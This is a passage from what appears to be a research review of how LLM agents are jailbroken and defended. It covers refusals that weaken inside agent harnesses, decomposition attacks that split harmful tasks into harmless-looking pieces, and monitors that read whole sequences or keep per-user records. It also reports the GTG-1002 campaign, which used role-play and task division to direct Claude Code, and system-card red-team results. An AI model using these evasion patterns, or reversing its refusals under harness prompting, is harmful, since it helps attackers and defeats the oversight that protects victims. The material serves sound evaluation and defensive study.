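OpenHands also rewrites the user's request before passing it on. Without this rewriting, clear refusals rose from 53% to 67%, which suggests that the new wording sometimes made a request sound milder, but the agent still completed a third of the harmful tasks. On real websites, the agent clearly refused only 10% of the time, compared with 53% on the imitation sites. It completed just one task in 30 because real pages were harder to operate, so a more capable agent might have completed more.

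### Role prompts and the full research process

Deep-research agents plan an investigation, search the web over many steps and write a long report. In *Deep Research Agents Bring Deeper Harm*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) tested one such open agent, WebThinker, mainly with QwQ-32B, an open reasoning model from Qwen. They added features to the model one by one and sent it 313 harmful requests from the StrongREJECT benchmark. They used a judge model to classify each response as a refusal or not.

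| Setup | Responses not judged refusals (%) |
|---|---|
| Raw model | 7 |
| With a role prompt | 16 |
| With a role prompt and web access | 19 |
| With a role prompt, web access and long demonstrations | 23 |
| Full WebThinker process | 42 |

The role prompt roughly doubled the rate, while web access and long demonstrations added little. The largest increase, 19 points, came with the full process. Chen and colleagues conclude that working in several steps weakens refusals independently of the other additions. Their test supports this, but the setup in the last row changes several things at once, including the number of calls, how the system restates the request and when it writes the report.

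The starting figure is also uncertain. The ablation lists 7% as the judge's result for the raw model, but the main results list 0% from the judge and 7% from counting responses without refusal keywords. If 0% is right, the role prompt accounts for 16 points rather than 9. The final increase from 23% to 42% doesn't depend on the starting figure.

Retrieval seems to have affected the reports more than the refusals. Removing it from the full process left the share of non-refusals about the same, but lowered a score for how detailed and usable the reports were from 2.31 to 1.71. This agrees with the evidence from retrieval without an agent, where documents did the most harm by supplying the answer.

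A further test found that restating a harmful question as work for a role reduced refusals far more than assigning the role alone. Without a role, 10% of responses to the harmful questions contained no refusal words. With role prompts, such as planner or article editor, the rate was 13% to 22%. When the model instead received the tasks that WebThinker would derive from the question for each role, the rate was 51% to 76%. But a derived task may be much milder than the original question, in which case the absence of a refusal isn't necessarily a failure.

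Chen and colleagues also trained two probes on QwQ-32B's activations, one to detect refusals and one to detect harmful content. Assigned tasks moved the activations away from the pattern typical of a refusal. In the final writing stage, the second probe classified the content as harmful, yet the model kept writing. When the researchers directly weakened the refusal pattern in the activations, the share of non-refusals rose from 8% to 32%. This shows that the pattern influences refusals. The researchers also present it as proof of the cause, but the harness could still weaken refusals in other ways.

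Refusal rates also depend on the harness. The same model failed to refuse 42% of requests in WebThinker but 16% of the same requests in MiroFlow, another research agent. The method used to identify refusals can make an even larger difference. With Qwen2.5-72B inside WebThinker, 77% of responses contained no refusal keywords, but the judge classified only 10% as non-refusals.

### Coding agents and refusals that don't last

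*Breaking the Code* (Saha, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared seven models with and without the OpenHands coding agent on openly worded requests for malicious programs. A judge model classified the results as harmful or not.

| Model | ASR without the agent (%) | ASR with the agent (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 34 | 15 |
| OpenAI o1 | 10 | 19 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 43 | 64 |
| Qwen3-235B | 11 | 26 |
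| Mistral Large | 32 | 58 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 54 | 60 |
| Llama-3-8B | 35 | 73 |

The 1.6-fold increase reported in the paper is the average of the seven ratios. The average ASR rose by about 13 percentage points, from 31% to 45%. GPT-4.1 is the only model that appeared to become safer, but this may be an artefact of the test. The agent was willing to help in about 35% of cases and often asked a clarifying question first. Nobody was there to answer, as a real user would have, so it frequently wrote no code.

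One possible reason for the increases, judging by the agents' logs, is that a model that first refuses a request can reverse itself in later steps. In the example Saha and colleagues describe, the model refused, and OpenHands sent the standard message it uses when an agent stops early, telling it to continue. The model then began to plan, recast the request as an educational demonstration and built a working program over later steps. Chiang and colleagues saw similar reversals in web agents.

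Whether many steps help or hurt therefore depends on what the harness does with a refusal. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of refusing at each of five steps, and any refusal ends the task. The chance that it finishes is

0.9^5 ≈ 59%

Now suppose a model refuses 90% of the time, but the harness tells it to continue after every refusal. The chance that it complies at least once in five calls is

1 − 0.9^5 ≈ 41%

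In the first case, repetition gives the model more chances to stop. In the second, the harness retries the request for the user, and a model that would comply 10% of the time on a single try complies four times as often. Both calculations assume that the steps are independent, but real steps are not, because the model also receives its earlier replies.

Wording also made a large difference. Saha and colleagues also used requests that described a harmful program's behaviour without naming the program. In OpenHands, GPT-4.1's ASR was 15% for the openly worded requests and 49% for the indirect ones. All seven models had a higher ASR with the indirect wording. The published comparison with raw models covers only the open wording, so it doesn't show whether the agent made indirect requests more likely to succeed than they would be in chat.

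Two harnesses can also differ in which wording they handle badly. With GPT-4.1, a second coding agent, SWE-Agent, had an ASR of 29% for openly worded requests and 33% for indirect ones. Across both kinds, the two agents had almost the same ASR, 31% for SWE-Agent and 32% for OpenHands, so an operator who compared only the totals would miss the difference between them.

A coding agent also receives the files in its workspace, which can make a harmful request resemble ordinary work. When the researchers asked the agent to complete an unfinished malicious program, GPT-4.1's attack success rate was 88% with a single file and 91% with several. With an empty workspace, it was 32% across both kinds of wording. The file context alone can't explain the rise, because the tasks were different and much of the harmful code was already present. However, averaged over six models, only 4% of the single-file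 tasks produced harmful code that ran without errors, compared with 31% of the multi-file tasks.

### Whether refusals can carry over to agents

If refusals weaken in agents because developers trained models to refuse mainly in chat, developers could add agent tasks to that training. The weakness would then be specific to a generation of models rather than common to agents in general.

Some results from newer models fit this view. In the tests by Lee and colleagues, DrugAgent raised the ASR of direct requests by 70 points on GPT-5.2, 46 on GPT-5.5 and 18 on GPT-5.6-Luna. None of the five harnesses, DrugAgent included, raised GPT-6-Luna's direct ASR, and two lowered it by one request. In WebThinker, the share of GPT-5.4's responses that the judge did not count as refusals rose from 0% to 10%, a much smaller rise than QwQ-32B's.

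But explicit refusals were not the main reason for GPT-6-Luna's low ASR. The model explicitly refused 46% of direct requests on its own and 9% in DrugAgent, yet an average run produced harmful answers to less than 3% of them in both cases. The remaining answers may have offered safe alternatives or been too vague or inaccurate to count as harmful. General incompetence at science is not an obvious explanation, because GPT-6-Luna scored 54% on GPQA inside DrugAgent, compared with GPT-5.2's 28%.

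The adaptive attack also raised GPT-6-Luna's ASR from 2% to between 8% and 30% across the harnesses. The 8%, in DrugAgent, represents only three more successful requests than the raw model's result, but the increases in the other four harnesses are too large for a few requests to explain. Whatever protected the model against direct requests was much less effective against an attacker who kept trying.

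Lee and colleagues do not say how OpenAI trained GPT-6-Luna. Safety training on agent tasks could explain the model's results, but the results are not evidence that it did. A proper test would give safety training on harmful agent tasks to only one of two copies of a model, then run both in the same harness. None of these studies did this.

Operators who can't retrain a model can change its instructions. Andriushchenko and colleagues added an instruction to refuse malicious or illegal activity and to give that rule priority. GPT-4o's refusals of harmful agent tasks rose from 49% to 83% on plain requests and from 14% to 89% under the jailbreak template. Mistral Large 2's refusals rose from 1% to 33% on plain requests, but it still refused nothing under the template. Saha and colleagues told coding agents to check both the request and the workspace for harm before starting. On the multi-file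 tasks, this cut compliance by roughly 19 to 43 percentage points on four of five models and had almost no effect on Qwen3-235B. They tested the instruction only on malicious projects, so the results don't show how much legitimate security work it would block.

A harness can also stop the process instead of relying on the model to refuse. Chen and colleagues checked WebThinker with their harmful-content probe at the end of each stage. After six warnings, the software discarded the unfinished report and returned a refusal. The share of responses that the judge did not count as refusals fell from 42% to 5% on StrongREJECT, and from 35% to 4% on another benchmark. The researchers warn that this rule may interrupt harmless research. Nobody had adapted the requests to evade the probe, so an attacker who knew about it might do better.

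## How dividing a task hides or reveals its purpose

An agent harness divides a task to complete it, but a user can divide one to hide its purpose. In a *decomposition attack*, a person splits a harmful task into requests that look harmless, sends them separately and combines the answers. The requests don't need unusual phrasing, because each one is for something that other people want for ordinary reasons.

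### Five questions about a town

Suppose a town holds a treasure hunt, and the organisers tell an assistant not to reveal where the prize is. A filter blocks the question "Where is the prize?" A player instead uses five separate chats to ask which street is the oldest, which buildings on it are open to the public, which of those has a clock tower, how many landings the tower has, and what stands on the top one. He can then work out the prize's location from the answers and the printed clues.

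A filter that receives one message at a time can't stop the player without also blocking tourists, who ask the same questions. A more capable filter would have the same problem, because none of these five messages contains the player's purpose. The only sign of it is that one person asked all five questions. A poem or a cipher, by contrast, contains the whole request, so a good enough filter could recover it.

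### What dividing a task does to refusals

Kothamasu, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Hidden in Plain Sight*, wrote 253 harmful tasks for office agents, such as tampering with audit records, and had GPT-4o divide each one into about six pieces. Three guard models each labelled about 97% of the pieces harmless. If a guard flagged each piece independently 3% of the time, the chance that it would pass all six is

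0.97^6 ≈ 83%

The researchers then gave the tasks to seven agents, whole and in pieces, and cleared the conversation after each piece. Six of the agents refused 88% to 96% of the whole tasks, but they refused at least one piece of only 6% to 17% of the divided tasks. Their rate of full success rose from at most 2.8% on whole tasks to between 43% and 68% on divided ones.

Small jobs are also easier to complete, which probably explains some of that rise in success. The seventh agent, Qwen3-Coder-30B, refused 24% of the whole tasks but completed only 16%, so it tried most of them and failed. The six more cautious agents might also have failed at many whole tasks if they had tried them. The fall in refusals is therefore clearer evidence than the rise in success that dividing a task hides its purpose.

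In *Magnet*, Isak and Dressman (2026) avoided this problem by changing only how they delivered the pieces. They tested nine models on two harmful goals, one involving phishing and the other an improvised weapon. They counted an attempt as successful if it met at least half the items on a checklist.

| Delivery of the same pieces | Average success (%) |
|---|---|
| All in one prompt | 18.7 |
| One at a time in the same chat | 26.0 |
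| Each in a separate session | 37.4 |

Refusals also made up a smaller share of the failures when the pieces were in separate sessions. This suggests that models use the rest of a conversation to recognise a harmful purpose, and that separate sessions remove this information. However, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.4 showed no meaningful rise. The averages also come from only two goals, so they are a poor guide to other kinds of harm.

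### Monitors that read more than one message

The obvious remedy is a monitor that considers a person's requests together. Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse*, measured how much this helps. They scored detectors by *AUC*, the chance that a randomly chosen harmful item gets a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one. A detector that guesses at random has an AUC of 0.5.

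Llama Guard 3, checking one prompt at a time, had an AUC of 0.71 for ordinary jailbreaks and 0.60 for the pieces of divided questions. Further training on examples of the same attacks raised these to 0.89 and 0.76. The test was hard because the harmless prompts were pieces of permitted questions about biology and similar subjects.

The researchers then tried to identify harmful users instead of harmful prompts. The simplest method, checking a user's most recent requests, fails if the user sends enough harmless requests to push the harmful ones out. They instead kept a *buffer* of up to 30 of each user's most suspicious prompts, however old. After each new request, a second model checks the buffer for signs that the user is pursuing something harmful. With Llama-3-70B as the second model, AUC rose from 0.71 to 0.86, though each request required one extra model call. With the smaller Llama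 Guard, it rose only from 0.76 to 0.79, so the second model has to be capable enough to recognize how the prompts are related. Large numbers of harmless requests still caused many more false positives.

*Monitoring Decomposition Attacks in LLMs with Lightweight Sequential Monitors*, also from 2025, proposed using an ordinary language model as a monitor. After each new message, the model receives everything so far and estimates how likely it is that the requests add up to a harmful goal. Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026) retested this design alongside several others in *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*. The table gives their results on divided tasks with the open model Gemma 4 26B as the monitor. They allowed each monitor to flag up to 10% of harmless conversations.

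| What the monitor judges | Harmful conversations flagged (%) | First flag at the right time (%) |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's current message alone | 78 | 33 |
| The whole sequence, for its overall intent | 96 | 17 |
| The whole sequence, for the agent's current action | 94 | 43 |
| The sequence, with the simplest 2025 prompt | 94 | 14 |
| Passages that a first model call picks out of the sequence | 93 | 50 |

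Reading the whole sequence caught most of the attacks that the single-message monitor missed. But the single-message monitor did surprisingly well, given that the guard models in the test by Kothamasu and colleagues let nearly every piece through. One reason is that it read the agent's messages instead of the user's requests, and the agent often took an openly harmful step before the end. The limit of 10% false positives was also generous, because few real conversations are harmful, so most flags would be wrong.

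The last column counts a flag only if it came between the agent's first harmful step and the tool call that completed the goal. Most of the badly timed flags came too early. Interrupting an agent during harmless preparation is disruptive, but only one of the 21 early flags the researchers examined came in a conversation that had contained nothing harmful so far. An operator who mainly wants to stop misuse might accept the other 20.

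A different weakness appeared when the attack came through an injected instruction in a tool result. The monitor that judged overall intent had an AUC of 0.52, while the one that judged the agent's current action had an AUC of 0.985. The malicious text was present whether or not the agent obeyed it, so only the agent's behaviour differed between the two cases. The monitors that judged actions were also affected by alarming words. Most of them flagged between 28% and 48% of conversations in which the agent had refused at the first harmful step.

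Rereading everything also becomes expensive. In a conversation of 70 messages, a monitor that starts from the beginning after every message reads

1 + 2 + … + 70 = 2,485 messages

instead of 70. Systems can store and reuse some of the computation, but the cost still grows faster than the conversation.

### Keeping a record across sessions

None of this helps against the treasure hunter if the monitor starts afresh with each chat. Isak and Dressman's detector, also called Magnet, keeps a record for each user. Experts first list the components a particular kind of attack requires. After each session, a language model reads the assistant's answers and marks each component as obtained (1) or not (0). The system combines the marks from all sessions with a logical OR, so a component stays on the record once any session has supplied it.

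In the treasure hunt example, a session about the oldest street would be recorded as 10000 and one about the clock tower as 00100. The combined record, 10100, marks two of the five components. If the operator sets the threshold at three, the next answer that supplies a new component triggers a flag. Repeating a question or chatting about the weather does not change the record.

The researchers compared Magnet with two other detectors on 336 cases, split between attacks and other use. A detector that checked each session separately found 44.6% of the attacks. One that gathered each user's 20 most suspicious messages found 72.0%, and Magnet found 75.0%. About 95% of each detector's flags were correct. The large gain therefore came from combining sessions, and Magnet found about five more attacks than the 20-message method.

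When an attacker flooded the record with 25 copies of one session, Magnet found 66% of attacks, compared with 43% for the 20-message method. Results with fewer copies were mixed.

Magnet relies on expert lists, so it can't detect an attack that nobody has broken down in advance. Because its record only grows, it may also flag innocent people. A web developer could collect most of the components of a phishing site over a year of honest work, and the random chats used as harmless examples would include few from developers like this.

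All of these methods also depend on knowing which requests come from the same person. Sun, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities*, prove that stronger protection necessarily blocks more harmless requests when a service can't link an attacker's accounts and harmless requests for the same information also come from unfamiliar accounts. They suggest reliable identity checks or a cost for opening new accounts, which would also affect honest users' privacy and access.

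### The GTG-1002 espionage campaign

In November 2025, Anthropic reported that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used Claude Code, the company's coding agent, against roughly 30 organisations and had broken into a handful of them (*Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign*, 2025). Anthropic calls the group GTG-1002.

The group built software that divided each intrusion into technical jobs and passed them to separate Claude agents. Each job looked legitimate by itself, and the agents were not told its wider purpose. The operators also falsely claimed that they worked for legitimate cybersecurity firms and that Claude was helping with defensive tests. Anthropic describes this role-play as the key to getting Claude to take part. The claim suited the divided jobs because security testers request many of the same ones. Since the group used both methods together,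 it is unclear from this case how well division alone would have worked.

Anthropic says the attack's sustained activity eventually led to its detection in mid-September 2025. At its peak, the operation sent thousands of requests, several per second. So a pattern across many requests exposed the group, as research on monitoring whole sequences would predict. But Anthropic doesn't identify the signal or say how long the operation had been running by then. The company spent the next ten days investigating and banned accounts as it found them, though detection didn't prevent the successful intrusions.

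Outside experts mostly questioned a different claim, that Claude carried out 80% to 90% of the tactical work without human help. In Live Science's *Experts divided over claim that Chinese hackers launched world-first AI-powered cyber attack*, Katerina Mitrokotsa of the University of St. Gallen described the operation as a hybrid in which AI worked under human direction. She noted that Claude had invented some results, including login details, which people had to correct. Seun Ajao of Manchester Metropolitan University also thought the account was probably overstated, but he found the division of tasks, among other details, credible. TechRadar's *Experts cast doubt over Anthropic claims that Claude was hijacked* and heise online's *Autonomous AI Cyberattack* reported similar doubts from other security specialists.

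Outsiders can't easily settle how much the software did on its own. Anthropic named no victims and published no technical traces, such as network addresses, that other companies could look for in their own records. But the degree of autonomy matters little for filters, because dividing a task hides its purpose equally well whether software or a person does the dividing.

### Several models on one task

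GTG-1002 used many copies of one model, but an attacker can also combine different models. Brown and colleagues tested this by having Qwen2.5-7B, a small model with weak safeguards, split a harmful question into pieces, send them to a stronger and better protected model, and assemble the answers. They used 50 multiple-choice biology questions that small models usually got wrong.

Asked directly, GPT-5 gave the right answer to 1.3% of the questions, because it refused almost all of them. Conventional jailbreaks raised this to 18.7% at most, and the best version of the divided attack reached 50.6%. Guessing among four options would get about 25%, so the gain is smaller than it looks. Against o3-mini, which already answered 78% of the questions directly, dividing them added only a few points. Dividing harmless questions made the answers worse. Dividing a question therefore helped by avoiding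 refusals rather than because two models reason better than one.

In this pair, the whole question goes only to the model that doesn't refuse it, so the model that would refuse has no chance to. Research on debate systems suggests that giving every model the whole request is not enough to fix this. In these systems, several models answer a question and then revise their answers after reading one another's. If one model objects, the others can still answer. *Amplified Vulnerabilities* (Qi, Zou and colleagues, 2025) found four such systems more vulnerable to jailbreaks than single models. Requests rewritten to exploit the debate format raised the average harmfulness of the answers from 28% to 80%.

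Extra models can also protect a system. In AutoDefense, which Zeng, Wu and colleagues proposed in 2024, one model works out the intention behind a finished answer, another infers what request could have produced it, and a third decides whether the user may receive it. Using Llama-2-13B in these roles reduced the attack success rate on GPT-3.5 from 55.7% to 8.0%. All of these models are now old, but the design differs from a debate in that the checkers examine the complete answer and can withhold it.

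Isak and Dressman cite a more recent test, the 2026 benchmark MOSAIC-Bench, which spreads a security flaw across a series of innocent-looking programming jobs. Coding agents produced the vulnerable code in 53% to 86% of cases, and models that reviewed the code afterwards approved about a quarter of it. If that quarter applied equally to every agent, between 13% and 22% of attempts would get through. The reviewers helped a great deal, but they were not reliable.

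The effect of adding models depends heavily on which models can stop the task. Suppose three models each receive a whole harmful request and independently refuse it 60% of the time.

| Rule | Chance that the request succeeds |
|---|---|
| Any model can stop it | 0.4³ ≈ 6% |
| The majority decides | 0.4³ + 3 × 0.4² × 0.6 ≈ 35% |
| One willing model is enough | 1 − 0.6³ ≈ 78% |

A single model would comply 40% of the time, so the same three models can make the system much safer or much more dangerous, depending on how they are arranged. As with layered filters, all three results would move closer to 40% if the models made the same mistakes, and false positives would add up if every model had a veto.

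A veto does little good if no model receives the whole task, because each model judges only its own harmless piece. Adding another step to a monitor that already has the whole sequence may also change little. In tests by Pramod and colleagues, a monitor that used one model call to pick out the relevant passages and another to score them caught 93% of divided tasks, compared with 94% for a monitor that read everything itself, although the two-step monitor's timing was somewhat better. Shahriar and colleagues found that existing benchmarks rarely cover messages between agents, so there is little evidence about how often a harmful instruction spreads through a larger group.

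### Limits on what a system can do

An operator can also limit the damage from a successful jailbreak, even without making the model harder to jailbreak. Suppose the company assistant that books the employee's Monday off can write only to her own calendar. A jailbroken model might still try to delete her manager's meetings, but the calendar program would reject the request. This check doesn't involve interpreting language, so verse, ciphers and divided requests don't affect it.

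Limiting how many services an agent can access could matter a great deal for office agents. The harmful tasks that Kothamasu and colleagues wrote required 2.6 services on average, such as a database and a file store, so an agent with access to only one service could not complete most of them. The limit would have to apply to the user as well as the session, because a user could otherwise open a separate session for each service and carry the results across.

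Operators can also require a person's approval before important actions. Shahriar and colleagues note that this approval may be the only difference between running a model as an assistant and running the same model as an independent agent. But a person who approves one small action at a time can miss the purpose of the whole task, just as a filter that checks one message at a time can. The approver needs to know the overall plan and shouldn't be the person who made the request. In the GTG-1002 campaign, the attackers themselves approved the move from scouting to attack.

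That campaign also shows the limits of permissions. The group connected Claude to its own hacking tools on its own machines, so it decided what the agents could do there. Permissions on the victims' systems could still limit what a stolen password opened, but Anthropic could only filter the requests or close the accounts. Permissions also do little when the answer itself is harmful, as with dangerous instructions that a user can read and copy.

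None of these studies ran the same attack with and without a permission limit, so the size of the limit's benefit is unknown. Measuring it would require checking what happened as well as what the model wrote. A judge that reads only the model's reply may count a jailbreak as successful even if the calendar program rejected the action. Kothamasu and colleagues mostly checked whether the files and databases had changed, which would count the same attempt as a failure.

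## What developers and outside testers report about products in use

Most of the experiments described so far used systems that researchers assembled themselves. For commercial products, much of the public evidence comes from *system cards*, documents in which developers describe how they tested a model and its safeguards. The measurements are useful, but developers often test the model and its filters on different prompts, so it is hard to calculate how much the filters reduce jailbreak success.

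### The layers around ChatGPT agent

ChatGPT agent, which OpenAI released in July 2025, can browse the web, run code and read files from connected services. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) treats it as having "High" capability in biology and chemistry, a level that requires extra safeguards under the company's own policy. OpenAI describes the decision as a precaution, made without definitive evidence that the agent could help a novice cause severe biological harm.

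OpenAI's agent has refusal training and two filters for biological content. A fast classifier first checks whether a text concerns biology. If it does, a slower reasoning model checks whether it belongs to a forbidden category. The filters check the agent's calls to external tools as well as the user's messages and the final answer. OpenAI acknowledges that a user might still briefly see forbidden information in the agent's visible steps before the system blocks the final answer.

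OpenAI tested each layer separately. Without the filters, the model responded safely to 87.9% of difficult prompts written by people with doctorates relevant to biosafety. The filters had these results on other test sets:

| Filter | Relevant content caught (%) | Flags that were correct (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Topic classifier | 96.0 | 73.7 |
| Reasoning monitor | 83.8 | 64.7 |

The reasoning monitor's test included jailbreaks that had got past an earlier version, so the monitor would probably do better on ordinary traffic. OpenAI says it chose to catch more harm and accept more false alarms.

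The last column of the table can't be converted into a false positive rate without knowing what share of the test cases were harmful, which OpenAI does not give. About 35% of the reasoning monitor's flags were wrong. If half the test cases were harmful, the monitor wrongly flagged about 46% of the harmless ones, but if only a tenth were harmful, it wrongly flagged about 5%.

Multiplying the published figures suggests that about 2% of the difficult prompts would get past all the layers. The model failed on 12.1% of them, and the two filters together would miss about 20% of those failures. But the three figures come from different tests, and the layers' failures may be correlated.

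### Outside tests of ChatGPT agent

OpenAI also had 16 experienced red-teamers attack an early version of the agent with its filters on. They made 179 submissions, of which 16 exceeded OpenAI's internal thresholds for biological risk. For those 16, OpenAI either fixed the problem or decided on review that its policy allowed the content. In another 25 submissions, the red-teamers reported refusals that seemed unnecessarily cautious.

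FAR.AI, a research organisation, spent 40 hours testing the agent over two weeks. It found three weaknesses that let attacks past some layers of safeguards but not all. It considered the agent more resistant to biological jailbreaks than other models it had tested similarly, but warned that the safeguards depended heavily on monitoring the agent's reasoning and tool use. Much of the protection could fail at once if an attacker defeated that monitoring.

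The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body, tested OpenAI's biological safeguards over four rounds, and OpenAI fixed weaknesses between rounds. UK AISI found seven universal jailbreaks that also worked on early versions of ChatGPT agent. OpenAI reports that it fixed all seven, but it had not yet shared the updated system with UK AISI for further testing when it published the system card.

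These testers had advantages that ordinary attackers lack. In an update on its work with the UK and US institutes, OpenAI says that UK AISI could read the safety monitors' reasoning and use models with some protections removed. OpenAI also switched off certain safeguards and account enforcement during testing so UK AISI could examine parts of the system separately.

This access makes weaknesses easier to find, but it also makes it harder to estimate how long an outsider would need. The card doesn't give the number of hours behind each of the seven attacks, so the count alone can't show whether universal jailbreaks are becoming harder to find, and it can't be compared with the hours that participants reported in Anthropic's bounty programme.

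OpenAI also tested whether the agent helped people without a biology background answer questions about making two biological agents. The average score rose from 44.7% to 50.5% for one biological agent and fell from 37.8% to 36.9% for the other. OpenAI designed the study to detect only a large effect, so the results can't rule out a modest benefit. The study also had no group that used the product without safeguards, so the small differences could mean that the safeguards worked or that the model would have been little help even without them.

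### GPT-6 Astra with its filters off and on

In September 2026, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, the first model that it rates "Critical" for cybersecurity. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes Astra as significantly harder to jailbreak than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The more detailed *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives results for the models without the filters used in deployment. The table shows how often each model refused a fixed set of jailbreaks.

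| Subject of the request | GPT-5.6 Sol (% refused) | GPT-6 Astra (% refused) |
|---|---|---|
| Biology, high risk | 5.8 | 97.3 |
| Biology, severe | 10.3 | 98.2 |
| Violence, moderate | 21.6 | 94.7 |
| Violence, severe | 48.3 | 98.3 |
| Cybersecurity | 59.0 | 91.5 |

The improvement is partly a result of OpenAI's choice of prompts, which other models wrote to defeat earlier GPT models. Sol was therefore almost bound to do badly, and a jailbreak written for Astra might produce a much smaller difference. OpenAI took half the prompts from an attacker it had not used to produce training data, to check that Astra had not just learned to recognise one attacker's methods. This makes the result more convincing but doesn't remove the bias against the older models.

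Sol's low scores also don't mean that most of these jailbreaks worked on the product. In an August post on its preparations for Astra, OpenAI says it had significantly strengthened the filters around GPT-5.6 and then invested more in the model's own refusals for Astra. A test without filters measures those refusals, which changed more than any other layer between the two releases.

SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks, tested Astra and Sol with safeguards on. Astra refused 82.9% of the requests that SecureBio thought it should refuse, compared with 66.2% for Sol. But Astra also refused 4.7% of harmless requests, compared with 1% for Sol.

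SecureBio counted evasive answers as refusals, and it had noted in its assessment of Sol that the remaining answers varied in how dangerous they were, so its result is not an attack success rate (ASR). Its figures also combine the model's refusals with the filters' blocks, so they don't show which layer caused the increase.

Four private red-teaming companies also attacked Astra with its safeguards in place. OpenAI told them which stage had blocked each attempt, the kind of information that helped McKenzie and colleagues defeat a layered system. None found a jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria, which are based on how much forbidden help a jailbreak unlocks and how much of the model's ability it preserves. They may still have found narrower jailbreaks, or ones that made the model much less capable.

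OpenAI's own automated searches did find new jailbreaks that got Astra to help develop software exploits, so the outside companies' result doesn't show that no serious weaknesses existed. OpenAI's testers could read Astra's reasoning and the internal safety policies, and one part of the work used about 200,000 GPU-hours. OpenAI then added protections against these jailbreaks.

OpenAI trained Astra's biological refusals separately from its filters so that the two would be less likely to fail on the same prompts, a problem Luo and Han found in combinations of guards. OpenAI does not report how often both failed together, so it is unclear how well the separate training worked.

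The security company Gray Swan tested Astra on 1,810 selected indirect prompt injection attacks. It estimated that at least one of 15 attempts would succeed in 8.5% of scenarios, down from 27.0% for Sol. Astra had safeguards enabled in this test, and there was no matching test of the raw model, so it's unclear how much of the improvement came from the model and how much from its safeguards.

### The same model with different safeguards

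Anthropic sells one model as two products, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which have identical weights according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026). Fable is available to the public and blocks some tasks in areas such as biology and cybersecurity. Mythos has looser restrictions in these areas, and Anthropic gives direct access to it only to people and organisations it has vetted.

Anthropic used the same arrangement for the previous versions, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which it also describes as the same underlying model. When Fable 5's filters detect a cybersecurity task, an older and weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for those versions reports that, as a result, Fable 5 performed about as well as Opus 4.8 on the company's cybersecurity tests, while Mythos 5 scored far higher on tests of skills such as exploit development. A filter can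 therefore remove much of a model's advantage in a dangerous field without changing its weights.

These tests measure ability, so they don't show how well Fable's filters resist someone trying to evade them. The switch to Opus 4.8 helps only if the filters recognise a cybersecurity task, so a jailbreak that disguised the task well enough would give the attacker access to the stronger model.

The restrictions also affect legitimate users. In *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz called the range of biological questions that triggered the switch sometimes comically broad. Anthropic says Fable 5.1's filters cause fewer false positives than Fable 5's did at launch but still activate more readily than those around its Opus 5 model. It accepted this because Fable 5.1 is better at cyberattacks and a missed request could do more harm.

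In its cybersecurity assessment, Anthropic found no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak of Fable 5.1. This is consistent with the red-team study that obtained 1,282 harmful answers from the same product, because a harmful answer can be unrelated to cybersecurity or not severe enough to count as critical.

The 5.1 system card says that Mythos 5.1 as a product has more permissive safeguards than Fable, but that the version in its evaluations has none. The Mythos results may therefore overstate what a vetted customer could do. The card also reports that standing safety instructions on Claude.ai improved the model's handling of harmful requests, so even Mythos's own refusals can differ between a test and a product.

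OpenAI has a similar programme, Daybreak Blue, which lets approved security workers use the same model with fewer restrictions. The table shows OpenAI's published figures for how often the models completed two kinds of task with ordinary access and with Daybreak Blue.

| Model and task | Ordinary access (%) | Daybreak Blue (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, creating a test exploit | 5 | 90 |
| GPT-6 Astra, creating a test exploit | 2.4 | 92 |
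| GPT-5.6 Sol, simulated attacks for defenders | 8 | 66 |
| GPT-6 Astra, simulated attacks for defenders | 7.4 | 76.9 |

Changing only the account's access changed Astra's completion rate for test exploits by about 90 percentage points. Astra with Daybreak Blue was still restricted, since it fully completed only 3.5% of a separate set of advanced cybersecurity requests. These tests were not jailbreak attempts, but they show that applying a result from one type of account to another would be misleading. An attacker could also steal a vetted user's account instead of searching for a jailbreak.

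### Protections that act after a bypass

When an attack gets past the model and its filters, the developer can still review accounts, restrict or ban users, pay people to report weaknesses, and fix the filters. These measures don't prevent the first harmful answer, but they can make a long campaign of attacks much harder.

OpenAI assumes in its biological threat model that an attacker would need help over weeks or months. In *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology*, OpenAI says it combines automated detection with human review, and may suspend accounts and, in extreme cases, notify the police. With Astra, it can also add monitoring or move a suspicious account to stricter filters before banning it.

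The value of bans depends on the number of attempts an attacker needs. Suppose each harmful attempt has a 2% chance of leading to a ban. The chance of making 100 attempts without one is

0.98^100 ≈ 13%

This assumes the attempts are independent. An attacker with many accounts could start again after each ban, which is why OpenAI also tries to identify people who return. Businesses that build on OpenAI's models can choose to attach an identifier to each of their users, so OpenAI can act against one person instead of the whole business.

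Direct evidence that bans work is limited. During testing of ChatGPT agent, OpenAI sent two days of red-team traffic through its enforcement system. The system queued every active red-teamer for human review, and the reviewers banned them all. The process can therefore catch people who repeatedly attempt biological jailbreaks, but the test didn't measure how it would handle someone who sends a few disguised requests among many harmless ones, or how many innocent people it would ban. Bans can also come too late, as they did for some victims of the GTG-1002 campaign.

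Tiered access, in which vetted users face fewer restrictions, lets a developer use stricter filters for everyone else. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that OpenAI planned to give a small group of testers Astra's most advanced cybersecurity features and warned that its safeguards might wrongly flag legitimate activity. The Daybreak Blue figures show that the tiers change what the model does, but they don't show that the vetting keeps attackers out. OpenAI lists compromised accounts among the risks.

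Bug bounties pay outsiders to report jailbreaks. OpenAI's programme for ChatGPT agent asked selected researchers to find a single jailbreak strategy that worked on a series of biological tasks. The company also searches social media and its own traffic for new jailbreaks. When staff confirm one, they can update the filters, change the policy or retrain the model.

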